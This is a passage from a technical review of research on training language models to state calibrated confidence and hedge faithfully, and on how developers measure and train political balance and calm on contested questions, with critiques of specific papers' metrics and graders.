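Marking a single answer right or wrong gives the model a noisy signal, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores either 1 or 0. The model has to see many similar questions to learn the average. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) instead give the model an estimated probability for each question.

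They first sample several answers to the same question and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. A matrix of the similarities between these vectors, scaled so that its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on sum to 1, gives the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. It reaches its maximum, ln *N*, if the *N* answers have nothing in common, because every eigenvalue is then 1/*N*. Platt scaling then converts the entropy into the probability that the answer is wrong, using an S-shaped curve fitted on questions with known answers.

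Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to state this number directly. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the uncertainty it states and the target, and any distance below 0.05 counts as 0.05. As in Rewarding Doubt, the answer is already fixed when the model states its uncertainty.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. On 2,000 held-out questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.420 to 0.072. Part of the drop comes from the prompt, because asking the untrained model to reflect before stating its confidence lowered its ECE to 0.342. They give no accuracy figures, since their training does not target the answers.

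They also trained the same model with a Brier reward on right-or-wrong labels, which gave an ECE of 0.157. The RLCR reward also includes a point for correctness, which this version leaves out, so the comparison does not show that their method beats RLCR. The Brier version was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815 for the model trained on entropy targets. So on the training tasks, the advantage of the entropy targets is in getting the level of confidence right.

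Targets based on the entropy of a model's samples don't catch a mistake the model makes every time. If it has learned a false date and gives that date in every sample, the entropy is zero, and the model is trained to be as confident as when it consistently gives the right date. Bani-Harouni and colleagues object more generally that a model trained on constructed targets can't be better calibrated than the targets allow. A reward based on the correct answer would penalise the confident mistake.

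### Signalling doubt during the reasoning

A confidence stated at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares it with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact.

They reward the final confidence, *q*, with 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the same as the RLCR reward. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a test that counted only exact matches as right, two forms of supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4% and left the ECE above 0.20, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 27.4% and reached an ECE of 0.036. Supervised fine-tuning did best in the tests by Xie and Yaldiz and their colleagues, but those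 tests measured token probabilities and compared it with reinforcement learning that ignored confidence.

The marker has its own reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. Using the marker gives the higher expected score when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The scores in the table thus set a confidence threshold for using the marker, but the model still has to answer, and a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

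Across six sets of factual questions, training with the marker raised accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5% and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from formatting, since the untrained model produced the required answer line in only 59% of its responses and the trained one did so almost every time. Calibration error can't be calculated for the marker because it has no number attached. Guo and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that model marked a similar share of its wrong answers.

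Another program can use either signal to decide when to step in. In one test, the program looked up documents when the model signalled doubt and then let it answer again. The model with the final confidence got 41.6% of the questions exactly right, with documents looked up for 48.1% of them. The model with the marker got 40.9% exactly right, with documents looked up for 61.4%. The final confidence, the simpler signal, was therefore at least as good for deciding whether to trust or check a complete answer.

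### The answer key

Every method in this section needs an answer key. Damani and colleagues check HotpotQA answers by exact match and math answers with a program. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept a trivia answer if its words overlap enough with the reference answer, and Guo and colleagues combine exact match with a similar overlap measure. Jenane and colleagues have a language model compare answers with the reference. They use this comparison to produce the curve that turns entropy into a probability, but not to compute the reward.

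The stated confidence is therefore an estimate of whether the checker will accept the answer, which is not always the same as whether the answer is true. In one HotpotQA example, the question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the paragraphs with the answer are missing. The RLCR model inferred from the French and Italian films in the other paragraphs that he was French, and stated a confidence of 0.4. The answer key lists "Lithuanian-born French", so a checker that requires an exact match marks the answer wrong. A model trained on enough such cases will learn to lower its confidence where the key is too strict.

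Contested questions other than forecasts usually have no answer key, so the reward has no value of *c* to use. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that where rules can't check an answer, the verdict of a language model acting as judge, or of a reward model trained on human preferences, could replace *c*. That may work for a long factual answer that a judge can compare with a reference. On a question of values, however, a stated confidence of 70% from a model trained this way is an estimate of the chance that the judge will agree with it.

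## How can a model be trained to hedge in words that match its uncertainty?

A reward program can compare a stated confidence of 0.7 with whether the answer was right, but it can't do this with "probably" until someone assigns the word a number, and readers disagree about what that number should be. Models also pick up style easily from examples, so a model can learn to hedge without hedging more on the answers most likely to be wrong.

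In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2 13B, an open model, who directed each of two films and told it to convey any uncertainty. Its answer for *Anything Else* named Woody Allen, with a caveat that he might have shared the job. Its answer for *Two of Us* named John Henderson, with a caveat that this could not be confirmed with absolute certainty. The caveats sound about equally serious. But when the researchers sampled five answers per film from a fine-tuned version of the model, four of those about *Anything Else* named Allen, while those about *Two of Us* named four different people, none of them Henderson.

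### Hedges and probabilities

One way to attach numbers to hedges is to ask readers to rate them. Tao and colleagues had four commercial models write answers at five levels of confidence, and collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences. They then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean that careful raters gave for that level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

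On this set, the researchers' small model had a root-mean-square error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when it was asked how confident each sentence sounded. They discarded three-quarters of the ratings, so readers disagree more than the test set suggests. The comparison also probably favors the small model, because it was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter.

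A developer can also do the reverse and assign a phrase to each range of confidence. Eikema and colleagues based their main list on psycholinguistic studies of how people interpret such phrases, and tested a second list to see whether the choice of list mattered.

| Confidence | Main list | Alternative list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible | highly improbable |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible | improbable |
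| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely | doubtful |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible | maybe |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely | reasonably possible |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely | good chance |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely | highly probable |
| 0.90 to 1 | certain | definite |

Training worked about equally well with both lists, but for the alternative list the researchers also changed the grader model's instructions to match. The result therefore shows that a model can learn whichever list the developer chooses, but not that users will read "reasonably possible" as 55 to 70%.

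Any such list gives each phrase a single meaning. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses a Beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1, to represent the confidence a hedge expresses. A wide curve can represent a phrase that leaves the speaker's confidence vague.

### Early work on matching hedges to accuracy

The idea of training a chatbot's wording to match its accuracy predates ChatGPT. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions in TriviaQA correctly but sounded confident on 29% of them, and 14% of those confident answers were right. Its settings required at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know".

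Mielke and colleagues trained a calibrator on answers marked right or wrong to estimate, from the chatbot's internal representations, how likely its answer was to be correct. They then used a version of the chatbot fine-tuned to obey control tokens to reword the answer so that it sounded as confident as the estimate warranted, as in "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." They report that this greatly improved the match between wording and accuracy.

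Band, Li and colleagues extended the idea to long answers in *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024). According to Eikema and colleagues, Band's team used a language model to summarise several sampled answers, and combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning so that the hedges on each statement reflected how often such statements were correct.

### Faithful calibration and its score

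Both of these methods need an answer key, but faithful calibration does not. It is the match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. Researchers can't observe internal uncertainty directly, so they estimate it from how consistently the model answers the same question.

They sample perhaps 20 more answers and have another language model check whether each one contradicts a claim in the original. The share that don't is the model's confidence in the claim, *C*. A grader model also rates how certain the claim sounds, from 0 to 1, which gives its decisiveness, *D*. For an answer with *N* claims, the faithfulness score is

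$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|D_n - C_n|$$

Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and "possibly" has 450,000 inhabitants. None of the 20 extra answers contradicts the capital, while 4 give a different population, so the confidences are 1 and 0.8. If "possibly" counts as 0.5, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85. The score would be 0.90 without the hedge and 0.975 with "very likely" (0.85) in its place. A model therefore gains nothing by hedging more than its own answers warrant.

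To score a test set, researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins by the model's confidence, average the scores in each bin, and then average the bins equally. Without equal weighting, a model could score well by sounding certain on a test where it answers most questions consistently. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised version. Each bin holds the same number of answers and is weighted by the range of confidence it covers, so a model that is never very unsure doesn't lose points for empty bins.

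A score of 0.75 means little without other evidence that a model's hedges vary with its confidence. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that attached "possibly" (0.5) to every single-claim answer would have an average gap of 0.25 and would score 0.75. Both papers describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but that figure fits a model that always sounds certain, whose average gap would be 0.5 under the same spread.

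### Fine-tuning a model on its own answers

Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses supervised fine-tuning. It builds each training example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from its other answers to the same question.
4. Add the hedge that the list assigns to that confidence.
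5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The training questions came from PopQA, a dataset about films, books and people, many of them obscure. Generating the data took 15 hours, with ten sampled answers for each of 5,654 questions, and fine-tuning a model took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Nearly all the answers contained a single claim, so the researchers skipped the step of splitting answers into claims. In one version, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence. In a version that needed less computation, a program added a sentence such as "It is likely." to the end. The table gives the faithfulness scores on PopQA.

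| | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge in the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Even the best scores are not far above the 0.75 that a model would get by always saying "possibly". The hedges do carry information. OLMo2 13B used every phrase on the main list, and shuffling its hedges at random among its answers would lower the score to about 0.63 (taking each phrase at the middle of its range). The model also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on the three datasets.

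This wording can be misleading. More than half of this model's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", so a user who asks who directed *Two of Us* may read that it is almost impossible that Roger Michell did. That implies the model has good reason to rule Michell out, when its low consistency means that it doesn't know the answer. "I don't know, but my best guess is Michell" would be more accurate.

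Tao and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen3-8B. They measured how consistently the model answered 200 SimpleQA questions, then trained it on sentences that larger models had written at the corresponding level of confidence. The questionable difference is that the prompt gave the larger models the reference answer, so Qwen learned to state that answer with a hedge that described its doubt about its own answers.

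The results were mixed. On an open version of Natural Questions, the ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the ECE fell only from 0.778 to 0.755, and telling the untrained model to hedge when uncertain lowered it more, to 0.715.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues first train the model's numerical confidence scores, then convert them to words. Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also uses the model's ability to judge its own performance (the "metacognitive" part).

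They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 after every sentence. To choose questions for reinforcement learning, they have the model answer PopQA questions in hedged words and rate from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. They keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

The model then writes 32 answers to each question, which also serve as the samples for estimating its confidence in each sentence. The faithfulness reward is the average of 1 − (*c* − *g*)² over the sentences, where *c* is the confidence the model states for a sentence and *g* is the confidence estimated from the samples. This reward has a weight of 12 in the total. The rewards for being correct and for matching stated confidence to correctness each have a weight of 1, so RLMF still uses an answer key,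 though only lightly. Two more rewards, for following the format, have a weight of 3 each.

RLMF adds a self-assessment to ordinary GRPO. The program asks the model how confident it is that its stated confidence matches its true confidence, and compares the reply with the share of sentences whose stated confidence really was within 0.10 of the estimate:

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2$$

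If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, the program multiplies the excess by 1 + *Z*. Suppose half the sentences were within 0.10 and the model predicted 0.9. Then *Z* is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A prediction of 0.5 would have given the maximum multiplier of 2. The training thus favours faithful answers, especially those whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

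In the final stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer using suitable hedges for each score and a description of the desired style. A developer can change the style or the list of hedges without repeating the reinforcement learning. But the trained model itself expresses its uncertainty only as numbers, so every answer hedged in words needs a second model.

The main tests covered ten tasks, including trivia, science, mathematics and spotting false statements. Liu and colleagues compared RLMF with Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning, a prompt from *MetaFaith* (2025) that asks the model to reflect on its confidence, and reinforcement learning without the self-assessment.

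| | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| RL without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

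Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63% for Qwen and by 9% for Llama. Without the self-assessment, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 when judging whether a given response contained a hallucination. The researchers also noticed that standard reinforcement learning often produced garbled text, so part of the 63% gain may come from avoiding it.

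RLMF's scores varied little across tasks and training data. Both models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on every task with numerical confidence, and training on mathematics, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. The expressed confidence also followed the estimated confidence at both ends of the scale, which would not happen if a model always said "possibly".

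The claim that training on one dataset carries over to nine others needs qualifying, because the initial fine-tuning used 200 examples from each of the ten tasks, with confidence estimates. Leaving out this fine-tuning weakened the results on other tasks. The choice of questions mattered too. When the researchers picked them at random, Qwen's faithfulness score was 0.76 and its accuracy fell to 23%.

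Liu and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, prompting them to hedge faithfully, and these scored lower (0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But they ran these models with reasoning off or at its minimum, and Tao and colleagues had found that GPT-5 hedges considerably better when it reasons for longer, so the comparison may understate what these models can do.

The rewriting stage has a clearer advantage, since human judges preferred its hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

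### Consistent mistakes

Like Jenane and colleagues' entropy targets, the faithfulness score doesn't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 20 samples, stating this without a hedge gets a perfect score, while adding "possibly" lowers it to 0.5. Training for faithfulness would therefore remove any hedge the model already used for this answer. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. They think correctness should come from earlier training and from additions such as document search.

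How much this matters depends on how well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured with the Brier score (lower is better). After RLMF, Llama's consistency scored 0.26, while giving every answer a 41% chance of being right, the model's average accuracy, would have scored 0.24. So on these tasks, even perfectly faithful numbers from Llama would have predicted its accuracy slightly worse than a constant guess. Qwen's consistency was more useful, scoring 0.19 against 0.25 for a constant guess.

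A developer could apply Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to contested questions because it needs no answer key. But consistency across samples is a poor guide to what the model should say on these questions. If a model takes the same side on the minimum wage in all 20 samples, the faithful answer states that side without a hedge. A model that sets out both positions in all 20 samples is just as consistent, so its answer would score no higher for faithfulness.

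## How are balance and calm measured on contested questions?

A model can be consistently one-sided, so evaluators can't measure balance by checking whether its answers agree with each other. They have to assess what the answers say. Developers mostly use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Researchers have also asked people whether they approve of an answer, and used a program to look for hedging words.

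### Paired requests

Anthropic automated its Paired Prompts test in November 2025. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task. Some tasks call for one-sided writing, such as a persuasive essay, while others require the model to evaluate the evidence or say whether it would support a policy.

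Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. An answer gets credit for opposing perspectives if it acknowledges the other side, directly or through caveats such as "however" and "although". The third measure counts refusals.

A pair of one-sided essays can be even-handed, so scores for even-handedness and for acknowledging opposing views can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, the highest share among the six models tested. A higher share may not be better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure.

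Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models grade answers with the same instructions. The table compares their grades with Sonnet 4.5's.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on whether a pair is even-handed | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of the tested models' scores: even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation: opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
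| Correlation: refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

In a similar test with human raters, agreement was only 85%. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people do.

These percentages are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most pairs pass. The six tested models had an average even-handedness score of about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. If the human raters were about as lenient as Claude, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The correlations are also based on few models, and one of them, Meta's Llama 4, scored far below the rest on even-handedness, which by itself raises a correlation.

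The graders also disagreed most about the even-handedness of Llama 4. In Anthropic's appendix to the test, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, which is the kind of empty hedging a test of balance should catch. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not engaged with the request. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The graders had the same instructions, so they must have weighed them differently.

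The test covers mainly US politics and scores only single replies to short prompts, so it can't detect a model that starts out balanced but drifts towards the user's view over a long conversation. Anthropic found that a system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before a conversation, can noticeably change even-handedness. It ran some models with their system prompts and others without, so each score applies only to the configuration tested.

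### Slanted questions and angry users

Paired Prompts has no score for calm. OpenAI's October 2025 test has one because some of its questions come from an imagined angry user. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting and gender roles.

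GPT-5 in reasoning mode grades every answer for five kinds of bias. The examples in the table are invented replies to one of OpenAI's charged questions, about why the US is funding "racist border militarization".

| Kind of bias | What counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | What you call "militarization" is ordinary border security. |
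| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance | It's a disgrace, and the racists behind it have blood on their hands. |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | I think Congress should cut the border budget. |
| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one of several legitimate views when the user hasn't asked for one side | An answer that gives only the humanitarian case |
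| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a valid reason | I can't discuss immigration. |

A calm answer must neither escalate a user's anger nor invalidate it, but avoiding one can make the other more likely. For example, a model that never adopts an angry user's words may start correcting them, and the user may feel lectured.

The grader combines the five kinds of bias into one score from 0 to 1, where 0 means none. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the company reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even OpenAI's reference answers, created to illustrate its standard, did not score 0, so part of every score reflects the strictness of the criteria. An average near 0.1 doesn't show whether a model is slightly biased in many answers or strongly biased in a few.

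The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderate bias on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions produced the most. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. The GPT-5 models showed less bias on charged questions than the older models did, but they still did worst on those questions.

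OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As the company says, the low figure partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred were about politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader but, unlike Anthropic, doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human raters or another company's model. In both tests, the company uses its own model to grade its products by its own idea of balance.

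### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, let people on the two sides of an issue decide what counts as neutral. Suppose that *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' average approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, *P*, if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest:

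$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

They call this point maximum equal approval. Equal approval alone is not enough, because both sides could rate a refusal equally low, at 0.30. If another answer gets 0.68 from one side and 0.69 from the other, the refusal is not on the frontier and can't count as neutral.

The study covers 20 US policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. The questions ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. For school vouchers, they had to write a neutral question. They collected eight answers to every question, each about 150 words. Five were default answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a paragraph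 of equal length for each side.

The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives their average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The last column shows how often each type of answer came closest to maximum equal approval among the eight.

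| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral, share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
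| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

The balanced answer's score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the percentage of people who approved. On this scale, 0.5 stands for "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 for "agree", so the average participant came close to approving of the answer. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

A model loses some approval when it presents both sides instead of agreeing with the participant. The loss was 0.06 among participants on each side, or about 8%. When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the loss was at most 2%. It was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer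 on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

Four of the five default answers got more approval from the liberal side, by 0.06 to 0.12. The lean varied by issue, and most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech. Grok's average approval was nearly equal on the two sides, but its answers were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in 20, because other answers usually did better with one side without doing worse with the other. Approval was lower for answers to charged questions than for answers to neutral ones, especially among default answers. This fits OpenAI's results, even though people graded the answers here.

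The comparison is somewhat unfair to the default answers, because the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a detailed plan for the balanced answers but specified only length and light formatting for the default ones. Balance may also put users off more than the ratings suggest, because participants rated replies to other people's questions. Someone who has just typed an angry question may be less patient with a paragraph that makes the other side's case.

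### Counting hedges

Paying 7,434 people at least $2.25 each costs more than $16,000, so a developer is unlikely to repeat the survey for every new version of a model. A program can check answers for hedging words at almost no cost. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program in one of five trials of a system that searches for patterns in a model's behaviour.

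In the hedging trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash is the investigator and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini is the target. The investigator proposes a type of contested claim that the target might state too confidently, such as claims about nutrition or the causes of historical collapses. It writes questions on the topic, and the program marks an answer as unhedged if it contains no word from a list of hedges. The investigator then tests statistically whether more than 33% of the answers are unhedged. Because it tests many patterns and some will look real by chance, the method limits the expected share of false findings, which is set to 10% in this trial.

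With 600 questions per run, the system found an average of 12 patterns of unhedged answers, and 11.7 of them were confirmed on 100 new questions each. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own hedging produced 7.5 claims per run, of which fewer than one was confirmed, so a model's description of its own hedging is a poor substitute for counting how often it hedges.

The 33% threshold comes from the investigator's instructions, according to which a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. Madras and colleagues don't derive this figure from anything. The program doesn't check which claim a hedge qualifies, so a long and otherwise overconfident answer passes if it contains a single "perhaps" about a side issue.

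The paper describes the task as comparing contested topics with settled ones, but its printed instructions cover only contested topics. A matching count on settled topics is necessary, because a model that hedged every sentence would pass a test on contested topics alone.

Counting hedges and grading for balance can also give contradictory results. The table shows scores for two answers, both from the start of this report, to the question of whether a $20 minimum wage would lead to job losses. The scores come from applying OpenAI's criteria by hand and counting hedges with a list assumed to include words such as "probably" and "perhaps".

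| Answer | Hedge counting | OpenAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| It would probably cost some jobs, though perhaps not many. | Passes, with two hedges | Asymmetric coverage, because it gives only one view |
| Some economists expect employers to cut staff or hours. Others expect better pay to reduce turnover and raise spending, which would offset part of the cost. | Fails as unhedged | Little or no bias, because it gives both views and takes neither |

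Each answer passes one test and fails the other. Training a model only to pass hedge counting could produce answers that take sides tentatively, and training it only on OpenAI's criteria could produce answers that never indicate how strong the evidence is.

### The wording of the questions

A model's measured slant also depends on how the evaluator writes the questions. Many researchers use templates such as "What is your opinion on X?" and fill in the topic. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares 2,700 prompts made this way with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real user prompts as examples. Both sets covered the same six topics (immigration, climate change, AI and three wars), the same three types of request, and users who were neutral or took one side.

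OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered all the prompts. Three models from other developers rated which side each answer favoured on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. For prompts meant to come from a neutral user, the answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts were templated and 0.07 when Claude wrote them.

Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. When prompts asked for information about climate change, responses leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 without. The neutral template referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and Chalkidis thinks the model took this to imply that the problem was severe. He had already dropped a more suggestive version that mentioned the "severity" of climate change. On the other four topics, responses to templated prompts were also close to neutral, about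 0.1 points away on average.

The experiment doesn't establish which set of prompts gives the right answer, because there were too few real prompts to measure the model's lean. Three human raters found Claude's prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less realistic, which is some reason to trust the smaller figures. The judges agreed less often about the answers to Claude's prompts, and Chalkidis thinks this may be because those answers were more hedged and nuanced. If so, the wording of the questions would affect hedge counts as well.

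The type of request also affects what is measured. When users asked for help with writing, the model mostly took the side they wanted, and Chalkidis argues that this measures obedience more than the model's own stance. Paired Prompts partly avoids the problem by comparing how well the model follows requests from each side. But if one request in a pair is more loaded or harder to argue than the other, the grader may attribute to the model a difference that comes from the prompts.

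### Whether the balance is deserved

None of these tests measures whether a question should get a balanced answer. If the topics in Paired Prompts included the false claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, a model could get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally strong essays for and against it. It would also get credit for opposing perspectives if it added a paragraph for the other side to each essay. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, but none of the three scores measures accuracy, so the test depends on its designers to choose topics that are really contested.

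OpenAI's criteria come closer, since they penalise one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and allow the model to disagree with the user about facts. But the grader, GPT-5, still has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, and readers can't see those judgements in the final score. If GPT-5 wrongly treats a question as settled, it will pass a one-sided answer from any model that makes the same mistake.

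In the hedging trial, the investigator decides what is contested. In their instructions, Madras and colleagues suggest asking whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body. A plain "no" would count as overconfident, however good the evidence for it was.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, and they tested only questions of values. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make the most widely approved answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future work. They also propose that an answer should represent any view that enough people hold, however implausible it is. Under that rule, the claim that vaccines cause autism would get its own paragraph if enough people believed it.

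## How are models trained to give balanced answers on contested questions?

Questions such as whether a $20 minimum wage is worth its costs have no agreed answer to grade against, so developers need other criteria for rewarding a model's answers. Researchers have used adherence to written principles, equal treatment of opposing sides, and the range of viewpoints included. A program or a grader model can score an answer on each of these without deciding which side is right.

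### Written principles

Anthropic trains Claude on written principles through character training, which Anthropic first used for Claude 3 in 2024. It is a variant of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a model, not a human rater, judges answers against written principles. Willison (2024) quotes the company's description of the process. Once staff have written the traits, it runs as follows:

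1. Claude writes messages that people might send and that bear on a trait. For a trait about fairness, one might be "Should the minimum wage be $20?"
2. Claude reads the traits and writes several answers to each message.
3. Claude ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings and uses reinforcement learning to move Claude towards the traits.

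In an interview quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, says the method works "without any human data". This makes it cheap and avoids human raters' dislike of hedges, but it also means that the rankings depend on Claude's sense of fairness. If Claude rates one side's arguments as slightly more thoughtful than the other's, its rankings will favour that side, and no published step would correct this.

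In 2025 Anthropic published seven political traits as examples of those it has trained on since early 2024. They are first-person statements, and in paraphrase they commit Claude to:

- avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, sow division or serve as political advertising;
- discuss politics objectively, without strong partisan stances where reasonable people can disagree;
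- explain different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or only conservative ones;
- answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal;
- keep its opinions to itself on controversial subjects such as abortion and gun control, though it is generally happy to offer opinions;
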